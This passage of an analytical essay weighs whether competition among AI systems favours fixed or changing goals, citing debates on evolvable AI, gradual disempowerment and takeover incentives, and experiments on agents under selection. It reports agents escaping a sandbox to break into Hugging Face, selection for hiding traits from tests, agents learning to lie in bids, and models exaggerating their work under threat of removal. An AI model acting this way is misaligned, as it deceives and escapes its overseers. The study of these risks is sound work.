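Hendrycks answers that competition will leave developers no choice, because a company or government that insists on cautious, transparent systems will lose to one that uses whatever is most effective. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite commercial competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the costs of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so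 many uses and its workings are poorly understood, though breeders also succeeded for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

The aviation comparison works best when customers bear the risks of what they buy. Airline passengers risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous airline, but a company that buys a ruthless AI system may gain from it while other people suffer the harm. Regulators also learned from plane crashes that killed only a tiny fraction of the world's people, whereas the first serious accident with a superintelligence might kill a large share of them.

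Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies it to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. By this definition, a system behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. For Boudry and Friederich, a self-aware system is selfish to the extent that it wants its own survival regardless of what its designers want. Customers could easily favour systems that are selfish in the first sense without making them selfish in the second, and people could lose control either way.

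### The 2026 exchange on evolvable AI

The debate resumed in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a warning titled *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS*. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction and choose what to select for, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems copy themselves in an open environment and human control breaks down. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation, which have appeared even in very simple evolving systems.

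They also doubt that breeding would stay under control. Any imperfect method of control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI systems with dogs. Breeding a dog for its coat or speed doesn't help it escape, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which makes them better at deceiving people. A system wouldn't have to be superintelligent to do harm, since even the rabies virus, which has no mind, manipulates the mammals it infects.

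A simple calculation shows when each side would be right. Suppose that one system in a million has a selfish trait that lets it leave 10% more copies in each generation than an ordinary system. If nobody interferes, systems with the trait will be as common as ordinary ones after about 145 generations. If developers find and delete more than about 9% of them in each generation, the trait dies out, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But suppose that another one in a million has the trait and hides it so well that developers find and delete only 5% in each generation. These systems still leave about 4.5% more copies than ordinary ones and become as common as them after about 314 generations, so the developers' tests have selected for concealment.

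The length of a generation matters as much as the rate of detection. If developers replaced their systems every six months, 145 generations would take more than 70 years, and the developers would have many chances to change their methods. Systems that copied themselves every day would go through 145 generations in less than five months.

Boudry responded first in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he took the evolutionary argument more seriously than the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself. He wrote that selection demonstrably produces aggressive creatures, whereas the other argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. In a later letter to *PNAS*, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but said the *PNAS* paper had overstated how close it was.

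Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that developers can only test how complex systems behave, and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They cited reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions and breaking into other computers to do so. They accepted that evolution hadn't caused this, but said it could allow a shift to the ecosystem scenario. They also argued that uncertainty doesn't justify waiting when the possible harm includes the collapse of human society.

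In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames such precaution for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution in places that turned away from nuclear power. He also denies that current language models deceive anyone for their own benefit. A moth whose wings mimic something else has no conscious plan, but its genes spread if the mimicry works. In his view, fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

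That last claim seems too strong. Developers keep and copy models that do well in tests, so a tendency to appear better behaved than they are could spread much as the moth's markings did. Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, argues more carefully that developers select parameters, designs and training methods rather than whole systems struggling to survive. Such selection could preserve a habit of misleading testers without giving any system a general desire to stay alive.

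A reader of Boudry's post offered recent evidence against his picture of AI systems that wait for instructions. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that AI systems can pursue a task in ways nobody intended, but it isn't evidence of natural selection, since the agents weren't the product of generations of competition for survival.

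The two sides disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues also want controls on replication. Boudry expects people to need tame AI systems to hunt down any agents that escape. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system had become able to evolve.

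The agreement about uncontrolled evolution is a problem for anyone who expects competition to eliminate paperclip maximisers. That competition would be among superintelligences that people don't control, so Boudry and Friederich's reassurance about domestication doesn't apply. They suggest that such systems would direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. A system might well be able to do this for its own copies and successors, but it can't direct its rivals' evolution. If those rivals grow faster by ignoring people, selection between systems continues however carefully each one plans.

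### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control even if every AI system does what its owner asks. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this could happen. Companies replace their workers and then their managers with AI systems, because those that don't are slower and go out of business. Automated companies increasingly buy from and sell to each other. Eventually these companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and no one can stop them.

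Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this argument beyond the economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing economic power can also make it harder for people to influence politics, which in turn makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

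This could happen so slowly that there is never an obvious moment to object. Suppose fully automated companies produce 1% of the economy's output and grow by 10% a year, while the part that depends on people grows by 2%. The automated companies produce half of all output after about 61 years and 95% after 100. By then the part that depends on people is about seven times its original size, so people may feel richer than ever. The trouble starts when both parts need the same land or energy and people can no longer afford it.

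People could still own the automated companies and live on the profits, or tax them and share out the revenue. AI advisers could warn them early about likely outcomes. These are good replies as long as owners and voters can enforce their rights. But if one country taxes its automated companies heavily or requires human managers, its rivals may overtake it. Countries would have to agree on limits before people lost the power to impose them.

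A single aligned superintelligence would have an advantage over several because it could give people what they needed without the risk of losing to a more ruthless competitor. Even if all ten systems in the thought experiment faithfully served their owners, competition between them could still leave people with little say.

### Wars and allies

People could also die in wars between systems that weren't trying to harm them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long, indecisive conflict might make humanity a "civilian casualty", even if many of the systems were aligned. They admit that if such conflicts were likely enough, people might be safer gambling on a single system.

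The comparison depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose ten independent systems survive and one aligned system is enough to protect people, so people start with a 65% chance of safety. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a war that kills everyone, people's chance of being alive falls below 10% after about 186 years. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, this takes about 1,870 years. A single system's 10% chance of keeping people safe doesn't shrink with time if its goal is secure. Several systems might therefore be safer for people alive today but more dangerous for their distant descendants, unless the systems found a way to make peace last.

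Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also hope that people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. This can work even if people have far fewer resources than the superintelligences. If two rival systems each have 45% of all resources and people have the other 10%, either rival can get a majority by allying with people, so people are as useful an ally as the other superintelligence. But if one rival has 51%, it doesn't need them. The two rivals could also join forces and divide what people own. And people would need some way to use their 10% without relying on machines that one of the rivals could take over.

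Having several systems could give each one less reason to try to take over from people. Suppose a system would get only 5% of what it wants in a world that people run, and nothing if it tried to take over and failed. If success would give it everything, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 5%. If it would have to share the world equally with nine other systems, and it valued resources in proportion to their amount, it should try only if the chance were above 50%. This is one of the better arguments for having several systems, although ten systems acting together might well have more than a 50% chance.

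### Slightly wrong goals

The thought experiment treats each system as either aligned or not. Carlsmith has examined an intermediate worry, that an AI system with slightly wrong values might create a world people would find almost worthless. Two sets of values that lead to the same choices in ordinary situations can lead to very different ones when an agent is powerful enough to rearrange a galaxy. For example, someone who wants the highest average happiness and someone who wants the greatest total happiness might agree about most of today's policies. Given unlimited power, the first might create a small population of ecstatic beings and the second a vast population of barely contented ones.

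Carlsmith notes that people often expect this problem to be less serious if power is divided, but he doesn't see a strong argument for that when none of the systems has quite the right values. If one system with slightly wrong values would fill the universe with paperclips, several might divide it and fill their shares with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which would be no better for a person who values none of these.

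He considers a few reasons for hope. Rivals might stop each system from pursuing its goal to an extreme, or their interactions might produce something healthier than a universe divided into private territories. He thinks the second deserves more work but finds neither convincing as it stands. A system that rivals confine to a tenth of the universe can still fill that tenth with whatever serves its goal.

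Dividing power among several systems helps more if their values are wrong in different ways and each cares a little about people. One might let people live as they choose in a single solar system, and another might be willing to trade with them. Carlsmith also doubts that maximizing paperclips is a fair example of slightly wrong values. A system with almost the right idea of being helpful and honest might treat people well unless it took that idea to extremes. Several such systems could be quite safe, but a single one could be too.

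### If the paperclip maximisers lost

Suppose the optimists are right that competition eliminates every paperclip maximiser. Imagine 100 equally powerful systems, of which 30 want paperclips or something similar, 60 want intelligence and growth for their own sake, and ten are aligned. If only the 30 disappear, the aligned share rises from 10% to 14%, but the other 60 survivors still have no use for people.

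If the ten aligned systems also had fixed goals, the same handicap could eliminate them too, leaving people to face 60 intelligence-seekers with no allies. Even lumpenspace concedes that a superintelligence need not be kind to people. An intelligence-seeking system may find people interesting for a while, but it could also want their land for computers.

Eliminating paperclip maximisers would benefit people only if whatever defeated them also gave an advantage to systems that looked after people. Customers and regulators can give such systems an advantage while they still choose which systems to buy, copy or shut down. If superintelligences no longer needed human approval, the advantage would have to come from somewhere else, such as aligned systems being better at winning allies.

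## Experiments on fixed objectives and on AI agents under selection

Researchers have compared search programs with and without a fixed objective, bred populations of AI agents under market rules, and measured how well language models keep to an assigned goal. These experiments bear mainly on whether a fixed goal is a handicap, though a few also bear on whether the winners of a competition would be useful to people. Nobody can yet run a competition between superintelligences to see which goals survive.

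### Searching without an objective

An experiment that seems to count against fixed objectives comes from robotics. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby obstacles and four that worked as a compass towards its destination. An evolutionary algorithm tried out a population of networks, copied the ones with higher scores, made small changes to the copies and repeated the process. Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring a network:

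- Objective-driven search gave a higher score the closer the robot finished to its destination.
- Novelty search gave a higher score the further the robot finished from the places where other robots had ended up.

All other settings were the same. They also tried giving each network a random score, to check that novelty search did better than random selection. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the destination.

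| Maze | Objective-driven search | Novelty search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the destination. A robot stuck in one gets a good score for closeness, but it has to move away from the destination before it can get any nearer. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out, so you have to push them inward to get free. Novelty search escaped the dead ends because it gave almost no reward to a robot that finished where an earlier one had.

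Each run allowed up to 250,000 trials. Someone who restarted after every failure would need over three million trials per solution with objective-driven search, and about 42,000 with novelty search.

Novelty search nearly lost its advantage when the researchers removed two outer walls. A robot could then finish somewhere new by driving off into empty space, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and objective-driven search in 2, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that could explore the whole universe would also have no outer walls. The result also depended on what counted as new. When the search treated all finishing points at the same distance from the destination as identical, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

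*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2018) later addressed the same problem in video games that rarely give useful feedback or give misleading feedback. The best earlier algorithm for Montezuma's Revenge had solved the first level in only one of ten attempts. The researchers reported that their new method, Go-Explore, had solved the game and set records on another, Pitfall. They still measured success by the score in the game, so the exploration served a fixed objective.

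The maze experiment has the same limitation as evidence about goals. The scoring rule was not the robots' final goal, and the networks that steered them had no information about it. The rule also never changed. Novelty search rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new throughout the experiment. The experiment therefore compared two search methods, each with a fixed scoring rule.

Lehman and Stanley also kept a goal of their own, which was to find a robot that could reach a certain place. They measured novelty by where robots finished and counted a run as a success when one got there. A paperclip maximiser could do the same. When direct attempts to improve its factories got stuck, it could search for designs that were merely new, then keep any that turned out to make more paperclips. The result counts against an agent that refuses any step that doesn't immediately bring it more paperclips,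 but that agent's fault is being short-sighted, which is different from having a fixed goal.

### Breeding agents in a market

Joel Lehman and other researchers later proposed using a language model to produce the variations from which an evolutionary algorithm selects. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues used this technique to breed AI agents. All the agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before it starts a task.

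Each population had 20 agents, which all received the same problem in each round, such as working out (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The experimenters then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a variation of its prompt, and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't have succeeded by planning.

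Rewriting prompts might change behaviour even without selection. To check for this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition with no money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Every condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
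|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed because Claude needs to write out its working to get such sums right. Across 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. When the market charged for tokens but set no price on accuracy, the prompts that survived told the agent to answer at once and show no reasoning.

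Selection worked so quickly because of the size of the payments. In the market with fines, an agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round, and it needed 80% accuracy to break even. In the market with token charges, the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, so selection probably had not finished.

In the condition without selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. This could be chance, since the ten runs varied a lot, but it may mean that rewriting tends to make prompts more thorough. If so, rewriting could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. In the market with token charges, selection would have had to overcome that tendency, so the fall in accuracy to 10% is strong evidence that selection had an effect.

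Only the prompt varied in this experiment. Some prompts told agents to put accuracy before speed, which is rather like giving them a different goal. But each agent kept the prompt it started with until it went bankrupt or the run ended. Only the population changed, as in Arun's example of the paperclip-making machines. It changed because most families of prompts died out, not because any agent changed its mind. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

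The experiment is more informative about whether winners are good for people. A market that paid for answers ended up with agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues note that this resembles the selfish traits Hendrycks expects selection to produce, though none of their agents was pursuing its own interests. Customers who checked the answers would have stopped paying for them, and the fines had roughly the same effect. The danger is greatest where people can't tell good work from bad, which would include much of a superintelligence's work.

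### Fixed and learned trade-offs

Many agents have to balance a task against a rule. For example, an assistant told to share a document may find that the recipient has no right to see it. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled how selection shapes an agent's choices in such cases. In each generation, the environment rewards all copies of the agent for the same choice, either completing the task or obeying the rule. Only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

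Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations. A single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Let *f* be the share of copies that choose the task, and suppose each successful copy leaves two successors. The line multiplies by 2*f* when the environment rewards the task and by 2(1 − *f*) when it rewards the rule, so in the long run its typical growth factor per generation is

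2 × *f*^0.8 × (1 − *f*)^0.2

| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that one copy gets a reward | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 80% | 68% | +21% |
| 90% | 74% | +16% |
| 99% | 79% | −21% |
| 100% | 80% | extinction |

The line grows fastest when its copies choose the task exactly as often as the environment rewards it. This result depends on all the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced a separate risk, the line would do best if every copy chose the task. Copies can make different choices without having different goals. A paperclip maximiser that understood the danger could tell a fifth of its copies to obey the rule so that it would have more paperclips later.

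Brennan and colleagues then compared three kinds of agent in a simulated environment with 144 situations. In 60 of them, people never reward the task.

The simplest agent always chooses the task. On average its line lasts less than two generations.

Another gives fixed weights to the task and the rule, and is more likely to choose the task when more is at stake. It never commits all its copies to one choice, so its lineage survives. But if it gives the task any weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh any rule, so the assistant will eventually share a document that nobody should see if the request is urgent enough.

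The last agent learns. If it has met a situation *n* times and the environment has rewarded the task on *k* of those occasions, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*)

After 20,000 generations, the learner's line was growing about 0.5% more slowly per generation than the best possible line. The fixed-weight line, with the best weights available, grew about 7% more slowly than the best possible line. At those rates, the fixed-weight line would shrink about a thousandfold relative to the learner's over another 100 generations. But the learner's line grew more slowly than the fixed-weight line for roughly the first 1,260 generations and then had to make up the lost growth, so fixed weights could win a short contest.

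This is the closest these studies come to a competition between fixed and changing goals, but it tests strategies rather than goals. Brennan and colleagues assume that the agent's two objectives stay the same throughout. Learning changes only how the agent settles conflicts between them, even though the result looks like a win for changing goals.

The best possible line also never changes. In every situation it chooses the task exactly as often as the environment rewards it, and a line that started with the right proportions would beat the learner. The fixed-weight agent lost because its formula couldn't produce those proportions with any choice of weights. Learning is an advantage when nobody knows the right proportions in advance, or when they might change.

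Selection alone can have the same effect as learning. Brennan and colleagues show that if a population starts with a suitable variety of lines, each with its own fixed proportions, the population's average behaviour shifts exactly as a single learner's does. An observer who saw only the averages couldn't tell whether they came from one agent that learns or from many that never change.

A learner is a problem for people because it adapts to whatever provides its rewards. Suppose a learner has met a situation 100 times, and people rewarded it each time for following a rule. If it then moves to a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, it will probably break the rule at least once in the next 12 times it meets that situation. After 100 times, it will be breaking the rule half the time.

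A built-in prohibition doesn't gradually weaken like this, but it can't be corrected either. If people actually reward the task on 5% of occasions, a line that obeys an absolute ban dies out after 20 occasions on average. Designers who wanted to make human welfare a system's permanent final goal would face a similar choice, because the goal would be safe from bad influences but any mistake in it could never be corrected.

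Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the same 144 situations. Some kept training on their whole history, and others learned only from the latest observation. The researchers then moved all of them to an environment that rewarded only the task. After about 21 occasions in each situation, a network that had learned to predict rewards from its whole history was breaking rules 12% of the time in situations where people never reward the task. Similar networks without that history were breaking rules more than 97% of the time after three or four occasions. These networks are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers propose repeating the test on a language model.

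### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Language-model agents can also revise their own strategies. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent received a private description of its real abilities, costs and timetable. A language model playing the client chose a winner based on the bidders' statements, and another model with access to the private descriptions checked those statements for false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

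The table gives results for six models when their instructions didn't mention deception.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Turns with false claims before | Turns with false claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
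| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The agents had the same goal, winning the contract, before and after they rewrote their instructions. They changed their strategy and did much better, as the strategy-stealing argument implies an agent with a fixed goal would.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from lying. Before any revision, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so the false claims didn't begin with competition. The new instructions may also have made the bids more persuasive in honest ways.

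When Ying and colleagues guided the revisions towards honesty, Gemini won every contract. With this guidance, Gemini and Kimi made false claims in fewer of their turns, but they made more false claims per session, over five compared with just under four for agents that revised freely. Deceptive strategies seemed to transfer better. When agents took a strategy from one scenario into nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won all nine with guidance towards deception, while Qwen won about two-thirds with guidance towards honesty.

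Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means one that rare alternatives can't displace once most of a population uses it. Their experiment had no population and only one round of revision, so it couldn't test that claim. The clients also couldn't find out later that a bidder had lied and warn others. Honest bidders might do better in a market with reputations.

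### Do language models keep an assigned goal?

The strategy-stealing argument requires a paperclip maximiser to spend a long time behaving like an agent that only wants power and then go back to making paperclips. Experiments with language models can test, in a modest way, whether an agent can do something like this.

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a study of goal drift, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the model a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from staff and investors then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change. The drift score compares the model's investments with and without this pressure. If the model put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without pressure and 60% under pressure,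 the score is 0.2.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. All four drifted less when instructed to pursue that goal alone and ignore the other. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

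In another test, the models had to pursue a temporary goal before their main one. For example, a model might have to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size and then start reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models drifted from their main goal afterwards. A paperclip maximiser with this weakness might gather resources for so long that it never started making paperclips. Arike and colleagues attribute part of this drift to the models' growing tendency to continue the pattern of their own earlier actions.

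Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. They tested Gemini and Claude both with and without extended reasoning before each answer. Over 30 simulated quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models hardly drifted.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had strayed from its goal, then had it continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning generally carried on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

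A harder version began with 32 quarters under a temporary goal, and GPT-4o mini was in charge for those and the next ten. When the newer models took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the main goal and invested new money correctly, but failed to sell the shares they already held. In an AI system made up of many copies or successive versions, each would often have to take over work from another in this way. Drift in one could then spread to the rest, even if each would have kept its goal when working alone.

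Menon and colleagues also tested a deliberate change of goal, editing the system prompt after 15 quarters to replace profits with low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently carried on maximising profits, though Claude usually switched when it used extended reasoning. The models that carried on may not have noticed the edit, although their behaviour looks a little like goal preservation. Omohundro's argument concerns an agent that foresees a change to its goals and acts to prevent it, which this test did not require.

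In all these tests the model's goal came from a prompt, and the researchers varied either the prompt or the pressure on the model. In the tests with a temporary goal or an edited prompt, the assigned goal changed. None of the tests shows what goals, if any, a model pursues for their own sake. A model that drifts towards profits may have had the same underlying tendency all along, such as going along with whatever fills most of its recent messages.

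The better results for newer models fit the expectation that more capable agents will hold their goals more steadily. But developers train models to follow system prompts, so the improvement could come from that training rather than from a choice by the models. All the models in the two studies date from 2025 or earlier.

Competition can also cause a kind of drift. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4 work on tasks together over several rounds. In some debates, they also told the models that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform, while still stating that the task came first.

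In persuasive essays, this threat raised the share of answers that wandered off topic from about 15% to 81%, and the average score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. The models exaggerated the quality of their own work more often and attacked each other's work. On open-ended research questions, the threat made answers less accurate, but they wandered off topic slightly less often. On questions with a definite answer, accuracy fell only from 24% to 20%.

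This experiment varied only the prompt. Because the prompt described a contest with one winner, the models were partly following instructions. When an independent judge commented on the quality of each proposal, the off-topic share for essays fell to 9%. Checking the work also reduced the harm from competition in the arithmetic market, where wrong answers were fined.

### A contest nobody has run

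None of these studies has fixed-goal agents compete with changing-goal agents for the same resources. In each one, either the competing agents all kept the same objective throughout or the agents did not compete for resources. A direct test of the optimists' claim would need several features that these studies lack.

The agents would need a goal that uses up resources and brings no income. In the arithmetic market, an agent did well simply by earning money. A paperclip maximiser wants money to make paperclips, and the experiment would test whether having such a goal holds an agent back. The experimenters could give each agent a budget of computing time to invest in paid work or use for its goal, such as composing a kind of puzzle that nobody buys. They would have to count the puzzles as well as the budgets, because an agent that ended up with a small budget and a huge number of puzzles might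 have got exactly what it wanted, like the impatient traders in Blume and Easley's markets.

Two groups of agents would not be enough, because a difference between them could have several causes. With the same underlying model and equal starting budgets, the experiment could include:

- agents that keep their goal but can change their plans freely
- agents that can rewrite their goal whenever they like
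- agents whose goal the experimenters replace at random from time to time
- agents with the fixed goal of acquiring as much computing time as possible.

If the agents that rewrite their goals beat those that keep making puzzles, but do no better than those whose only goal is computing time, that would support Land's view that one particular goal wins. It would also count against the idea that flexibility is an advantage in itself. If agents with randomly replaced goals also beat the puzzle-makers, the advantage would probably come from not guarding a goal. If all four groups kept roughly equal budgets, Christiano's assumption would look roughly correct, at least in that environment.

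The rules would also have to change partway through in a way that made the old definition of a puzzle unclear. Lumpenspace expects fixed-goal agents to fall behind at such moments, because they have to work out what their goal now means. An experiment in a world that never changes couldn't detect this disadvantage. Separate versions of the experiment could allow agents to attack each other, read each other's goals or make binding deals, since each of these might reverse the result. A version with random removals, like the one in the arithmetic market, would show which changes had nothing to do with selection.

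Small burdens would take many runs to detect. In the earlier growth model, an agent that grows 1% more slowly than its rival has 48.3% of the total after ten doublings. If shares varied between runs with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, experimenters would need about 260 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. A 10% burden would leave the agent with 33.3%, and ten runs would be enough to detect it.

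The hardest part would be giving the agents final goals. A goal is easy to state in a prompt, but the drift experiments show that a model may abandon it under pressure or after reading another model's mistakes. Experimenters could instead train a goal into the model, then remove the prompt and test whether the agent still pursued the goal in situations unlike its training. They would need the same kind of evidence for the agents that rewrite their goals, because an agent could change the wording and keep pursuing its old goal.

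## What has been observed of AI systems, firms and states

### Leads between AI developers

The existing competition between AI developers gives some idea of how far the second superintelligence might be behind the first. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many language model tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and lasted a median of about seven weeks.

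These figures count models, not companies, so a company beating its own record also counts as a change of lead. For example, Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, begins with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December. OpenAI had led for 200 days when Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook them at the end of March 2025.

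Many of the leads were also very small. The table follows the highest score in Epoch's index from November 2025 to March 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release date | Score | Epoch's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
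| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |

The ranges overlap so much that some of these changes of leader may be due to chance. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress. None of the three companies was more than a couple of months ahead by this measure.

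Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly ability spreads beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months, or eight points, since January. Four months looks too short, because a gain of eight points takes nearly seven months at 14 points a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, also scored slightly lower than GPT-5 had more than eight months earlier.

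Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* support the same conclusion. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers may run open models through outside companies whose versions perform worse, which would make the gap look bigger in the private tests than it is.

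A model can be dangerous well before it matches the leading one. Epoch reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. With many systems, people would have to protect themselves from the weaker ones as well as the leader.

The gap between countries is longer than the gap between the leading companies. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every record-setting model since 2023, and that Chinese models were four to 14 months behind, with an average of seven. If each government took control of its country's developers, the gap between competitors would be several months instead of several weeks.

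### When a short lead is enough

Short leads favour a multipolar outcome only if progress stays fairly steady. A seven-week lead makes a system about 1.5 times as able as its rival if ability doubles every three months, but 128 times as able if it doubles every week. Progress was steady over the past three years, so we can't use the record from that period to predict how long a lead would last once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

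The arrival of reasoning models is a mild example of how a jump in capability can lengthen a developer's lead. The best score rose by about six points a year before they arrived and more than twice as fast afterwards. OpenAI introduced the new method and then led for 200 days, compared with a median lead of seven weeks. Its rivals had time to copy the method and catch up before OpenAI could use its lead to do anything decisive.

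There may have been another jump recently. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026 and leaves open whether this is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb. That is about 13 points above the score for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, in Epoch's earlier table. Steady progress would have added about eight. But Epoch recalculates the index as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, and much of the apparent jump may come from this recalculation.

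Developers can also be further ahead than the public record suggests. They can keep a system for their own use, so that rivals cannot study it or train their own models on its answers. If the leaders kept their best systems private, published scores might stay close while the real gap grew. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of an attack on another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

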